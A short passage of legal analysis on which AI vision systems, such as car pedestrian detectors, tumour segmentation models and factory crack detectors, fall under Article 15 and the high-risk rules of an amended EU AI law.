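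Article 15 won't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector even in 2028, but it could apply to a segmentation model that outlines tumours. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

Factory anomaly detectors are harder to classify. The amended law defines a safety component partly by whether its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A recital excludes AI used only for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". That exclusion clearly covers a detector for paint scratches. A detector for cracks in brake discs has a safety purpose, but it stays in the factory and isn't a component of the disc or the car, so it may also fall outside the high-risk rules.
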